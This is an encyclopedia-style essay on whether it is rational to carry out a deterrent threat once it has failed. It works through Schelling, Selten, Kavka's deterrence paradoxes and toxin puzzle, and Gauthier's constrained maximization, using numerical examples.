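# Is it rational to carry out a deterrent threat after it has failed?

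## The problem and the standard answer: judge each act when it is made (1960 to 1975)

Deterrence is the attempt to keep others from doing harm by threatening to punish them for it. States do this with armies and nuclear weapons, courts with prison, trade unions with strikes, and parents with punishments at home. Often the punisher loses little by carrying out the threat. The problem that interests philosophers and game theorists arises when the punisher would lose a lot.

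A country may have good reason to threaten retaliation, and to mean it, because its rival would see through a bluff. If the rival attacks anyway, a counterstrike would undo none of the damage and would harm the country further. Is it rational to carry out the threat?

The standard answer is that it is not rational to carry out a deterrent threat after it has failed. This answer rests on the act-by-act view, which holds that an act is rational only if, at the time of acting, it best serves the agent's ends from then on. An earlier resolution matters only if breaking it has bad effects of its own. Strategists and game theorists developed this answer between about 1960 and 1975, and it is still the textbook view in economics, though some philosophers reject it.

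A threat is sincere when its maker intends to carry it out if defied; otherwise it is a bluff. A sincere threat that someone has defied is a failed threat, and its maker must either carry it out or back down.

### One defender, a hundred possible attackers

A small example shows the conflict precisely. A defender faces one possible attacker and does not know what kind. Of every 100 possible attackers, 40 never attack, 50 attack only if they expect no retaliation, and 10 attack regardless. She loses 100 if she is attacked, and a further 10 if she retaliates. She must decide beforehand whether to threaten retaliation. Suppose for now that her threat would be sincere and that everyone would know it.

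The usual tool for such a choice is expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good or bad the agent judges it to be, counting everything she cares about, which may include other people's lives. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

| | 40 never attack | 50 attack only if they expect no retaliation | 10 attack regardless | Expected utility |
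|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | −100 | −100 | −60 |
| Sincere threat | 0 | 0 | −110 | −11 |

Without a threat, she is attacked 60 times in 100, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × −100 = −60. With one, she is attacked 10 times in 100 and retaliates each time, for an expected payoff of 0.1 × −110 = −11. So she should threaten. The threat prevents 50 attacks in 100, which is worth 50 to her, and leaves a one-in-ten chance that she retaliates and loses a further 10.

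The threat would be worth making even if retaliation were ruinous. If she loses r by retaliating, the threat has an expected utility of −0.1 × (100 + r), which is better than −60 as long as r is less than 500. At r = 499 she should still threaten, because the threat is better by 0.1, even though she would be resolving to respond to a loss of 100 by losing another 499.

The ten who attack regardless set the ceiling. If there were none, there would be no ceiling, since a threat that always works never has to be carried out. The American economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he observed that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. He later allowed for some probability that the other side errs or acts irrationally, in which case the harm from carrying out the threat does have to be counted.

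Once the attack comes, the defender knows that her attacker is one of the ten, so the fifty whom her threat would have deterred no longer count. She ends at −110 if she retaliates and at −100 if she does not. On the act-by-act view, she should not retaliate, and nothing in the earlier calculation changes these two numbers.

### Reasoning back from the last move

A game theorist would object that the figure of −11 assumes that the fifty who fear retaliation will expect it. The fifty have to ask what the defender would do after an attack. They can answer by backward induction, which means finding what a rational player would choose at the last move of the game, treating that choice as settled, and then doing the same for each earlier move, back to the first.

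The defender moves last. Retaliating would give her −110 and not retaliating −100, so she does not retaliate. An attacker from the group of fifty can work this out in advance, so he attacks. The defender can also foresee this, so she knows at the start that announcing a threat would change nobody's behaviour. Sixty in a hundred will attack whatever she says, and her expected payoff is −60 with or without the threat. Game theorists call a threat credible when carrying it out would be rational for its maker if the occasion arose. Hers is not credible, which leaves her 49 points worse off than she would be with a credible threat.

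The older test of rational play, Nash equilibrium, did not always give this result. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only her own strategy. Suppose the defender knows that she faces one of the fifty. There are then two equilibria. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender does not retaliate. In the other, the defender plans to retaliate and the attacker stays at home. She cannot gain by dropping her plan, because no attack comes and she never has to carry it out, and he cannot gain by attacking, because her plan is to retaliate. This second pair of strategies is an equilibrium even though she would abandon her plan if he attacked.

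The German economist Reinhard Selten closed this gap in 1965 with a requirement now called subgame perfection. A subgame is, roughly, what remains of a game from some point onward, treated as its own game. Selten required the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The subgame after an attack consists of a single choice by the defender, and "retaliate" is the wrong choice. The peaceful equilibrium therefore fails the test, and only the one in which the attack goes unpunished passes. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) judged that his definition still allowed some unreasonable behaviour at points that play does not reach, and replaced it with a stricter one. The stricter definition also rules out the defender's threat.

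When all hundred attackers are included, the plan to retaliate fails even Nash's test. Attacks now come one time in ten, and if the attackers' behaviour stayed fixed, she would do better by not retaliating (−10 instead of −11). Strictly, since she does not know which kind of attacker she faces, the right test is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which adapts Selten's test to games with incomplete information. It gives the same result, because retaliating lowers her payoff by the same amount whoever attacked.

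### The advantage of tied hands

Schelling described the problem before Selten treated it formally. In a 1956 essay, he singled out threats of mutual harm that the person making them has no incentive to carry out "either before the event or after". He noticed that this person still has an incentive to bind himself to the threat, because the benefit comes from the threat, not from carrying it out. Schelling therefore asked the practical question of how someone can arrange matters so that, after the event, he would have reason to do what he threatened.

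In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The seller, if he wants a sale, has to accept $16,000. The buyer gets a better price because he has made paying more than $16,000 worse for himself.

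In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argues more generally that having more options, better communications or full command of one's own actions is not always an advantage in a conflict. His neatest example is the secret ballot. Bullying a voter is pointless if he cannot prove how he voted, so taking away his power to prove it protects him.

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014), in his *National Security Strategy* lecture notes, models a simple crisis in which two sides each choose whether to escalate. If both do, each gets −5; if neither does, each gets 0; if only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. In the equilibrium he thinks most realistic, each side escalates with a probability of one in five and expects −0.2. If one side publicly destroys its own means of backing down before play begins, the other knows it will face escalation. It prefers −1 to −5, so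 it doesn't escalate, and the first side gets 1.

Schelling applied the same thought to rationality itself. A man who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling concluded that a person can have good reason to want to be less than fully rational. For readers who object to that wording on philosophical grounds, he offered a milder version, that a person can reasonably want to be able to switch off some of their reasoning powers for a while. The economist Roger Myerson (Myerson 2009) credits Schelling with great influence on the methods of game theory, although Schelling came to the field more as an outsider and critic.

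None of this conflicts with the act-by-act view. The bet makes walking away the buyer's best choice when the moment comes, and the burned bridge leaves no choice to make. The defender in the example would give up as many as 49 points for either kind of device. On the standard view, she cannot get the same protection through firm resolve alone.

### Closing the exits

Schelling's devices offer ways out of the predicament, so the philosophical question arises only when none of them is available. A case of deterrence is paradoxical when only a sincere threat will protect the defender, making that threat is the defender's best choice, and carrying it out would serve none of the defender's ends. The defender's case must meet five conditions to be paradoxical in this sense.

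The example assumes that no bluff will work. If attackers always believed a bluff, bluffing would be her best option, at −10, and she would never need to intend to carry out the threat. A weaker assumption is enough. If each of the fifty believes a bluff with probability p, bluffing is worth −60 + 50p, which is better than the sincere threat's −11 only when p is above 0.98. A bluff that attackers see through one time in twenty is therefore the worse choice. The case that started the philosophical debate, in the philosopher Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, includes the same condition. A superpower regards the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection, and is confident that the threat will succeed provided it really intends to retaliate.

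The problem assumes that the defender has no reputation to protect. Schelling remarked that an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more effectively than a private citizen because it has later claims to consider. If retaliating had better than one chance in ten of preventing another attack of the same size, its expected benefit would exceed her loss of 10 from retaliating, and the act-by-act view would recommend it. The problem therefore requires either that there be no later attack or that nobody whose later actions matter to her can learn how she responded. An all-out nuclear exchange comes closer to meeting this condition than most conflicts do.

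Retaliation in the example is not automatic. A machine that retaliated automatically would give her the same −11 as the sincere threat and leave her nothing to decide after an attack. The example leaves out the risk of false alarms. Slantchev notes that a warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to a stray satellite. A milder version of such a machine is an agent who makes the decision and whose pay depends on retaliating.

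Schelling also proposed a threat whose execution lies partly outside the threatener's control. "Row, or I'll tip the boat over" is hard to believe, but someone who starts rocking the boat, so that it may tip whether he wants it to or not, is more persuasive. He saw limited wars in the same way, as a means of raising the risk of a general war that neither side would choose. If an even chance of retaliation were enough to deter the fifty, a defender with such a device could expect −10.5, slightly better than the sincere threat. In *Credibility and deterrence*, the game theorists Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour (2000) object that the proposal stays within the bounds of rational choice only by having a disinterested third party, in effect chance, do the irrational thing. The defender in this case has no such device and must decide for herself whether to retaliate.

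The example assumes that she has no taste for revenge. If she valued the attacker's suffering at more than 10 points, retaliating would leave her better off than −100 and there would be nothing to explain. This assumption is about what she wants and does not require that revenge be irrational in itself, though some hold that it is. The philosopher Frederick Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out two grounds on which one might deny that a rational agent could be willing to retaliate. The first, which is all the example needs, is that retaliating means choosing worse prospects for oneself and one's group. The second is that a rational agent would not have senseless, destructive revenge among her ends, which presupposes that rationality is more than serving whatever ends one happens to have.

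Few real conflicts meet all five conditions exactly, and a strategist may fairly say that his job is to keep them from being met. The conditions serve to isolate a single question, because when all five hold, the only possible reason to retaliate is that threatening to do so was the right choice.

### A defender who would rather fight

Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, thinks that Cold War strategists created this problem themselves. He says their theory treats players as rational when others are deterring them and as irrational when they are deterring others. He quotes Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that for deterrence to work "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Any conclusion can be derived from contradictory assumptions, and Zagare observes that theorists who shared these assumptions have argued both for and against the spread of nuclear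 weapons.

His own theory, developed with Kilgour, keeps the players rational throughout and holds them to Selten's requirement, but drops the assumption that fighting must be the defender's worst outcome. Some defenders prefer conflict to giving in, which makes their threats credible.

In the example, suppose that retaliating would cut short an ongoing attack, leaving the defender at −90 instead of −100. Backward induction now implies that she would retaliate. The fifty know this and do not attack, so her expected utility is 0.1 × −90 = −9. She needs no special resolve to carry out the threat, so the puzzle disappears.

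Schelling proposed the word "warning" for telling the other side what one would have reason to do anyway, as when a householder tells a trespasser that she will call the police. Telling him that she will shoot is a threat, since she would presumably rather not. In these terms, Zagare's credible threats are warnings, and his theory explains how far warnings alone can deter.

Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* analyses a game with one more move, in which a challenger whose demand meets resistance must either press on to open conflict or back down. Conflict is the worst outcome for both sides, so neither has a credible threat to fight, yet the status quo holds. The challenger would back down at the last step, so the defender can safely resist. The challenger foresees this humiliation and makes no demand. Here too the defender does only what is best for her at the time, so the case is not paradoxical.

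How often real defenders prefer to fight is a question for historians and political scientists, and the answer surely varies with how much they would lose by fighting. Whatever the answer, a defender who would rather not fight, such as the one who must choose between −110 and −100, still faces the paradox. Zagare and Kilgour concede that it stands "in a narrow technical sense," but they offer credible retaliatory threats as an intuitively satisfying repair of the older theory, one that sheds light even on conflicts where war would be the worst outcome for everyone.

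## Kavka's paradoxes: an intention worth having to do something not worth doing (1978 to 1983)

The figure of −11 for the defender's threat rested on the assumption that the threat was sincere. Game theorists had asked whether an attacker would believe a threat that the defender would have no reason to carry out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asked whether the defender could even intend to carry out such a threat.

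Kavka approached the question as a moral philosopher and focused on threats that it would be wrong to carry out. In his example, a superpower needs to make a sincere threat of retaliation to deter its nuclear rival. If the threat failed, a counterstrike would punish the guilty leaders and keep them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of civilians, and the added fallout might destroy the human race.

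Kavka called such a predicament a Special Deterrent Situation. An agent is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. She probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people if she is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
2. Having this intention would very probably deter the offender.
3. The offence and the threatened retaliation would both do very great harm, in roughly equal amounts, or the retaliation would do less.
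4. If the offence took place anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In his 1987 book, Kavka dropped the comparison of harms. He instead required that the harms and probabilities, weighed together, clearly favour having the intention. This test is better because a threat that rarely fails can be worth making even when carrying it out would be far worse than the attack.

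Kavka expected few real situations to meet the definition, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working. It has less chance if the deterrer is a poor liar, if the offender knows her well, or if the deterrer is a group that must decide collectively. But he thought such situations would matter even if none ever occurred, because some widely accepted moral principles hold only on the assumption that nobody is ever in one.

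### Right to intend, wrong to do

One of these is the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka found it, at least implicitly, in Abelard, Aquinas, Kant, Bentham and Sidgwick. A man who plans a murder seems as bad as a murderer even if his victim dies of a heart attack before he can strike. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to make it acceptable. Someone who intends to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly a better person because the neighbour keeps quiet.

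Kavka's first paradox is that the principle fails in a Special Deterrent Situation. Retaliating in such a situation is wrong by definition. To show that forming the intention to retaliate is right, he needs one moral assumption, that when a very great deal is at stake one should choose the act with the highest expected utility. He limits the assumption so that even people who think some acts are always wrong could accept it. It applies only when the act would prevent great harm, people would otherwise probably suffer serious injustice, and the act brings at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as killing the innocent. Forming the intention meets all these conditions, since it will very probably prevent a catastrophe and will probably never lead to a killing.

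People ordinarily form an intention because they want to do the act or want what it will bring about. A deterrer wants neither, and forms the intention for the effect that having it will have on someone else. Kavka calls this an autonomous effect, meaning one that does not depend on her carrying out the intention. If the intention works, the occasion for the act never arises, so she can want very much to have the intention and still dread the act. The Wrongful Intentions Principle judges an intention only by the act intended, which in this case leaves out most of the intention's effects.

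The philosopher Anthony Kenny was not persuaded, arguing in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a conditional intention is innocent only if the act would be innocent once the condition was met. It is legitimate to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, because it is legitimate to imprison the convicted. But massacring civilians is no more legitimate after an attack than before one. Kenny liked to ask defenders of deterrence what they thought they should do if it failed. He said that anyone who sincerely replied that they would have to carry out the threat was "a man with murder in his heart".

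Kavka thought his critics tended to test his view on examples that lacked whatever made the deterrent intention defensible. The philosopher James Sterba had compared the deterrer to a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money, but hopes he won't have to. Kavka changed the story so that you stole the money from the gunman, who needs it back at once to pay for an operation that will save his child's life. It is then much less clear that his threat is wrong. On the charge of murder in the heart, Kavka granted that something is morally wrong with a person who has such an intention, and denied only that forming it must be a wrong act.

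### Why a good person cannot do it

That concession means that a good person may be unable to do the right thing. Kavka's second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent in a Special Deterrent Situation cannot intend to retaliate. She knows that she would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If she doesn't treat those reasons as conclusive for her, she is not moral. If she does but is still disposed to retaliate, she is disposed to act against her own view of the reasons, so she is not rational.

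Kavka argues that a deterrer who grits her teeth and pledges to retaliate is only trying to form the intention. He allows that some exceptional people might give themselves a disposition to act merely by pledging to act. But he denies that this would be a rational intention, because rationally intending to do something requires a disposition that arises, in the right way, from one's view of the reasons for doing it. The deterrer's reasons are all reasons for having the intention, not for retaliating. People can act for no reason without being irrational, but not when they recognise weighty reasons against what they are doing.

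Kavka traces the trouble to the fact that an intention completes one act, forming it, and begins another, carrying it out. The two acts usually serve the same goals, so judging the intention by either gives the same result. In deterrence, forming the intention serves the agent's goals but carrying it out defeats them.

A vengeful person, who wants to punish offenders whatever the cost to others, can form the intention and so do what is right. This contradicts the apparent truism that the right act is the one a good person would do in the same situation.

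Kroon (2004), in *Just Imagine*, calls Kavka's position agent-irrationalism, because it makes an option rational that no fully rational agent can take. He thinks one argument for it mistakenly assumes that people form a conditional intention by asking whether the act would be rational if the condition came about. Rational people need not consult a theory of rationality in order to choose. The argument still works in another form, in which the agent imagines that the attack has happened and notices which response her present beliefs and commitments incline her towards. She finds herself inclined not to retaliate, so she cannot intend to retaliate.

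Kroon rejects this form too, at least for milder threats. His example is a woman who could probably stop her partner's cheating by sincerely threatening to leave him, although leaving would only make things worse for her. He argues that a rational agent can build up such an intention in imagination beforehand, and that the act can then count as rational in light of that preparation, even if it would otherwise be irrational. An opponent will ask why the preparation should change what she has reason to do once the cheating continues, which is the same question that retaliation raises after deterrence has failed.

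### Self-corruption

A good person who can't form the intention can still try to become someone who could. Kavka's third paradox is that it may be right for a rational and morally good agent to corrupt herself deliberately. She can't change her values simply by deciding to, so she has to start some causal process, such as a programme of re-education, that she hopes will make her, for example, care more about retribution than about the lives of innocent people. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping that the other students' habits will rub off on him. Strategists had considered handing retaliation over to a machine or to someone known to be eager to punish, whereas Kavka's deterrer hands it over to her own future self.

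She can attempt re-education and keep the bluff as a fallback, which is Kavka's answer to the objection that bluffing is more likely to succeed. In the example of the hundred attackers, suppose that each of the fifty whom only fear of retaliation would deter has an even chance of believing a bluff. Bluffing alone then has an expected utility of −35. If she first tries to corrupt herself, with a 30% chance of success, and bluffs if she fails, her expected utility is 0.3 × −11 + 0.7 × −35, or −27.8. The attempt gains her 7.2 points, minus whatever she loses by becoming a worse person.

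Kavka took that loss seriously. Someone who drives dangerously fast to get a sick person to hospital deliberately accepts a risk of killing by accident. The deterrer who corrupts herself, like a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang, accepts a risk that she will one day kill on purpose. She also gives up some of her virtue, which many people think duty could never require. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, since anyone justified in the sacrifice would be preserving her integrity. Kavka replied that a person can act rightly now in a way that makes her less virtuous later. The reply seems sound, but it has the uncomfortable implication, which he accepted, that someone already corrupt enough to deter might do wrong by reforming. He suggested that the nations in the nuclear balance of terror might be examples.

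In 1978, Kavka saw no entirely satisfactory solution. By 1987, he had settled on restricting the Wrongful Intentions Principle to exclude what he called problematic intentions. Carrying out such an intention would do harm, but its autonomous effects are good enough to make it worth having overall. He still held that only a defective agent could have a problematic intention.

### Immoral or irrational

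So far, the problem with retaliation has been moral. The defender who loses a further 10 by retaliating has a different problem, because retaliating defeats her own ends. Kavka gives a case with only the moral problem. A man wants a serious offender to suffer and does not care at all about the other members of the offender's group, whom his retaliation would kill. If rationality means choosing effective means to one's ends, it would be rational for him to retaliate, though plainly wrong. The woman with the cheating partner has only the other problem, since leaving would defeat her ends but would not be wrong.

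Kavka suspected that some nuclear strategists had overlooked the moral side of retaliation. They worried about retaliating after a limited strike, because that would invite a second blow against their own country, but did not seem to find a similar difficulty in retaliating after an all-out strike, when the victims would be foreigners.

The two problems are parallel in the paradoxical case of deterrence, where the defender has no desire for revenge to give her a reason to retaliate. Kavka again concluded that it would be rational to form the intention to retaliate if one could, but that fully rational agents cannot form it, so it can be rational to try to make oneself less rational. On this view, a defender who sincerely threatens to retaliate must already have lost some of her rationality. If she regained it after the attack, she would not retaliate.

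Kavka thought the moral and rational paradoxes should have parallel solutions. His main opponent on retaliation, the philosopher David Gauthier, argued about rationality, and the later dispute has mostly been about rationality too. One can follow it without deciding whether nuclear deterrence is moral.

### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, removed the war, the victims and the threat from the problem. An eccentric billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She may then change her mind and keep the money without drinking.

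She can't intend to drink while planning to back out after midnight, because someone who plans to back out does not intend to drink. Perhaps she should really plan to drink, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But by the afternoon the money will already be in her account or not, and drinking can't change that. She knows this now, so she expects to leave the vial alone.

Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests the kind of device Schelling described. She could sign an agreement to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she does not drink, or hire a hitman to kill her in that case. The contract rules out such arrangements, as well as hypnosis. There is also no sign that past winners were the ones who drank. As midnight approaches, she can only mutter that she will drink the toxin.

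Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly under our voluntary control. If an intention were a command to oneself, someone offered a million dollars to intend to drink the toxin could give the command at midnight and collect the money. He thinks an intention is instead a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The money gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink. He compares this with belief, where a reward for believing something is not evidence that it is true.

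The argument depends on the premise that nobody can intend to do something she rightly believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do. Levy (2009) states this premise separately in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* and points out that one can't refute it by saying that the intention must be possible because it would be rational, since the puzzle puts that inference in doubt.

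One explanation of why the premise might be true, among those Semerani (2025) discusses in *Intentions, action, and reasons*, is that the million dollars is a reason for being in a certain state, and such reasons are not real reasons for intending. In *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, Rudy-Hiller (2019) finds this too strict. A person can sensibly decide something tonight just to get it off her mind and concentrate on other work, and that is also a benefit of having the intention.

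Rudy-Hiller also thinks the premise itself is false, and takes his counterexample from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ted suffers from a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across. He can only choose whether to drink it intentionally, and his intentions last unless he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. Ted will have no good reason to drink tomorrow, but he can still form the intention and win the money, because he has nothing to gain by revoking it. Rudy-Hiller proposes a weaker premise, that people cannot intend to do something if they believe they will have no motive that could explain doing it intentionally.

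This makes no difference for the ordinary drinker, but it might for a deterrer. Suppose she expects that anger would move her to retaliate after an attack, although she considers anger a bad reason. On Rudy-Hiller's premise, nothing then prevents her from intending to retaliate. Her threat would be sincere because she expects to act irrationally, and she may not need re-education.

Ordinary usage also gives Kavka little support. *Toxic intentions* reports three experiments suggesting that people consider intentions just as voluntary as decisions, and that the everyday concept of intention does not require a reason for the intended act. Because these results concern the concept, they do not settle whether anyone who took up the billionaire's offer could pass the scan.

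### The drinker has been paid

The only difference Kavka mentioned between the toxin and deterrence is that the deterrer's intention is conditional. The drinker knows that the vial will be in front of her tomorrow, while the defender has a nine in ten chance of never having to choose. Their positions also differ at the moment of acting. Suppose the million dollars is worth 100 to the drinker and the illness is worth −10, the same as retaliating is worth to the defender.

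| | Toxin | Attack despite the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Never forms the intention | 0 | −100 |
| Forms it but does not carry it out | 100 | −100 |
| Forms it and carries it out | 90 | −110 |

On the act-by-act view, the cases are alike, because carrying out the intention makes the agent 10 worse off and brings no benefit. But the drinker who drinks ends up 90 better off than if she had never formed the intention, while the defender who retaliates ends up 10 worse off than if she had never made the threat. The threat was a good bet, worth −11 against −60, but it failed, and the benefit that led her to form the intention is, as Kavka put it, "now unobtainable".

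Kavka thought that neither woman should carry out her intention. He expected readers to find this obvious in the toxin case, and used that case to argue that a rational intention does not make the intended act rational. The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees that drinking would be irrational, but Gauthier holds that it would be rational.

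## Gauthier's argument that retaliation would be rational (1984 to 1986)

Gauthier defends retaliation for the same reason he defends drinking the toxin. He thinks that if it was rational to form an intention, it is rational to carry it out, unless something has changed that the agent did not allow for when she formed it. An attack is not such a change, because the defender knew when she made the threat that it might fail.

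In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), Gauthier considered a nation that wants no nuclear strikes or, failing that, as few as possible. This preference rules out revenge as a motive, since a counterstrike would only add to the number. Gauthier argued that the nation should still sincerely threaten to retaliate, and should carry out the threat if it fails to deter an attack.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, divides the argument into steps, of which these are the essential ones:

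1. Intending to retaliate has a higher expected utility for the defender than not intending to, so it is rational for her to intend it.
2. A rational agent cannot intend an act that she believes it would be irrational to perform.
3. A rational defender can therefore intend to retaliate only if retaliating would be rational.
4. So retaliating would be rational.

Kavka accepted the second step, but he started from the claim that retaliating is irrational and inferred that a rational agent cannot form the intention to retaliate. Gauthier starts from the claim that the intention is rational and infers that retaliating is rational too. Both inferences are equally valid, so the dispute is about which starting point is more secure. A third option is to keep both starting points and reject the link between them, as the philosopher David Lewis did in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984).

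### When a threat is worth making

The first step depends on a calculation. Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, reproduces Gauthier's condition for a rational threat in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999). In words, the threat must reduce the probability of attack by a proportion greater than "the minimum required probability for deterrent success". In symbols, let n be the probability of attack without the threat and t the probability with it. The threat is rational if

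(n − t) / n > m

where m is the required minimum. To find m, imagine offering the defender a choice. She can suffer an attack and not retaliate, or she can take a gamble between no attack at all and an attack followed by retaliation. The chance of peace that makes her indifferent between the two is m.

In the example of the hundred attackers, she values peace at 0, an unanswered attack at −100 and an attack with retaliation at −110. She is indifferent when (1 − m) × −110 = −100, which makes m one in eleven, or about 0.09. The threat reduces the probability of attack from 0.6 to 0.1, or by five-sixths (about 0.83), so it easily meets Gauthier's condition. If retaliating made an attack worse for her by r instead of 10, m would be r / (100 + r), which reaches five-sixths when r is 500. This is the same ceiling as before because Gauthier's condition is the comparison of −11 with −60 in another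 form.

In this form, the test depends on the proportion by which the threat reduces the probability of attack. For a given m, a threat that cuts the probability from 6% to 1% therefore passes or fails exactly as one that cuts it from 60% to 10% does. Nuclear threats are hard to justify because m is so large. If retaliating would add ten times the loss of the attack itself, the threat has to prevent more than ten in every eleven attacks that would otherwise come.

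Schelling could have accepted this calculation for a defender with a device that bound her to retaliate. Gauthier also claims that the defender can act on the result without such a device, and that she is still being rational when she later retaliates.

### Would it be true because it would be useful?

MacIntosh thinks the argument looks bad at first sight. Gauthier seems to infer that retaliating is rational from the fact that it would help the defender if it were. Nobody would accept a similar argument that it will rain because rain would help farmers.

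He then suggests a defence based on the idea that rationality, unlike the weather, may depend on what would be useful. On the view that Gauthier shares with most economists, being rational means serving one's own ends well, so it is not absurd to ask which way of choosing would serve them best and to call that way rational. An agent who judges each act separately ends up with −60, while an agent who can resolve to retaliate and stick to it ends up with −11. Judging each act separately therefore does badly by the standard meant to justify it.

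MacIntosh does not think that this is enough. If intending to retaliate serves the defender's ends, and works only because it would cause her to retaliate, then the intention must be able to cause the retaliation, but it does not follow that the retaliation itself serves her ends or is rational. Gauthier needs a reason to judge acts by the dispositions behind them, and he gave one in a book about morality.

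### Constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that people who care only about their own ends would have reason to accept moral constraints on how they pursue them. He compares a straightforward maximizer, who always does whatever is best for himself at the time, with a constrained maximizer. She is disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, as long as she expects to benefit from the arrangement, and she keeps her part even when cheating would benefit her more.

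Gauthier's book describes becoming a constrained maximizer as "a choice about how to make choices" (quoted in MacIntosh 1989, *Two Gauthiers?*). Agents make this choice on ordinary grounds of expected utility, but afterwards they no longer make every choice on those grounds. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who rejects the theory, summarizes it as saying that a disposition is rational if having it is expectably best for us, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition (Parfit 2001).

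The test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers below show what one of them gets.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two straightforward maximizers therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

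If everyone could read everyone else's disposition perfectly, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and defect against straightforward maximizers. They would get 2 from each other and 1 from straightforward maximizers, who would never get more than 1 from anybody. If nobody could read anyone's disposition, straightforward maximizers would do better, because they would pass for cooperators as often as constrained maximizers did. Gauthier supposes that people are translucent, meaning that others can detect their real intentions better than chance, though not perfectly.

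Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, he fools her into cooperating 20% of the time, getting 3 while she gets 0, and otherwise both defect.

A constrained maximizer then averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 with other constrained maximizers and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 with straightforward maximizers, for an overall average of 1.3. A straightforward maximizer averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 with constrained maximizers and 1 with other straightforward maximizers, for an overall average of 1.2. The constrained maximizer does better overall, even though she gives up a point every time she cooperates.

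The result depends on the numbers chosen. If only a fifth of the population were constrained maximizers, they would average 1.0 and the straightforward maximizers 1.08. With these detection rates, the two dispositions do equally well when exactly a third of the population are constrained.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, criticizes the calculation for treating the makeup of the population as fixed. He first repairs Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, which calculations like this one leave out when they assume that two constrained maximizers who misread each other always both defect. He then objects that the argument may hold only for a single agent who joins a population of people who simply follow rules and do not choose their dispositions rationally. In the example, if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, an agent can't assume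 that half the population is constrained. Everyone has reason to become constrained if more than a third of the population starts that way, and to become straightforward if less than a third does. The calculation does not show that enough others will be constrained for Gauthier's agent to do well by being constrained herself.

Even so, the theory gives the deterrence argument the support it lacked. If a rational agent can cooperate when defecting would benefit her more, because cooperating expresses the disposition that serves her best, then she can retaliate for the same reason. Translucency plays a similar role in both cases, since an agent would not need a real disposition to cooperate if pretending worked as well, and a defender would not need a sincere threat if attackers always believed a bluff.

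### From promises to threats

Gauthier uses "assurance" to mean a sincere undertaking to do something for another person, at some disadvantage to oneself, in return for a benefit. Assurances and threats have the same structure. In both, the agent gains by making the other person expect a certain act, the expectation depends on her really intending it, and doing it would leave her worse off than not doing it.

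Finkelstein illustrates the case for assurances with two farmers who are about to retire. Clarence's field is ready to plough this week and Doreen's next week, and neither can manage alone. Doreen will help Clarence only if she expects him to help her in return, but by next week he will have no reason to. Clarence would pay someone $10 to force him to keep his word. The argument is that he would do even better to commit himself in his own mind, because he would get Doreen's help and keep the $10.

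The same reasoning appears to apply to the defender. She would give up as many as 49 points for a device that bound her to retaliate, and resolve would give her the same protection without giving up any points. Finkelstein describes the principle behind both cases as two-tiered reasoning, in which an agent chooses the best plan and then chooses each act by asking what the plan requires, as long as the plan allowed for the current circumstances.

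The saving is real only if resolve binds Clarence as well as the device does. The act-by-act view disputes that a resolution can do a hired enforcer's job, because the enforcer changes what Clarence will gain or lose next week, whereas a resolution does not.

By the time Clarence must do his part, his field has been ploughed, while the defender has gained nothing from her threat. Gauthier later gave this difference great weight, and in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) he acknowledges departing significantly at times from what he had argued in 1984.

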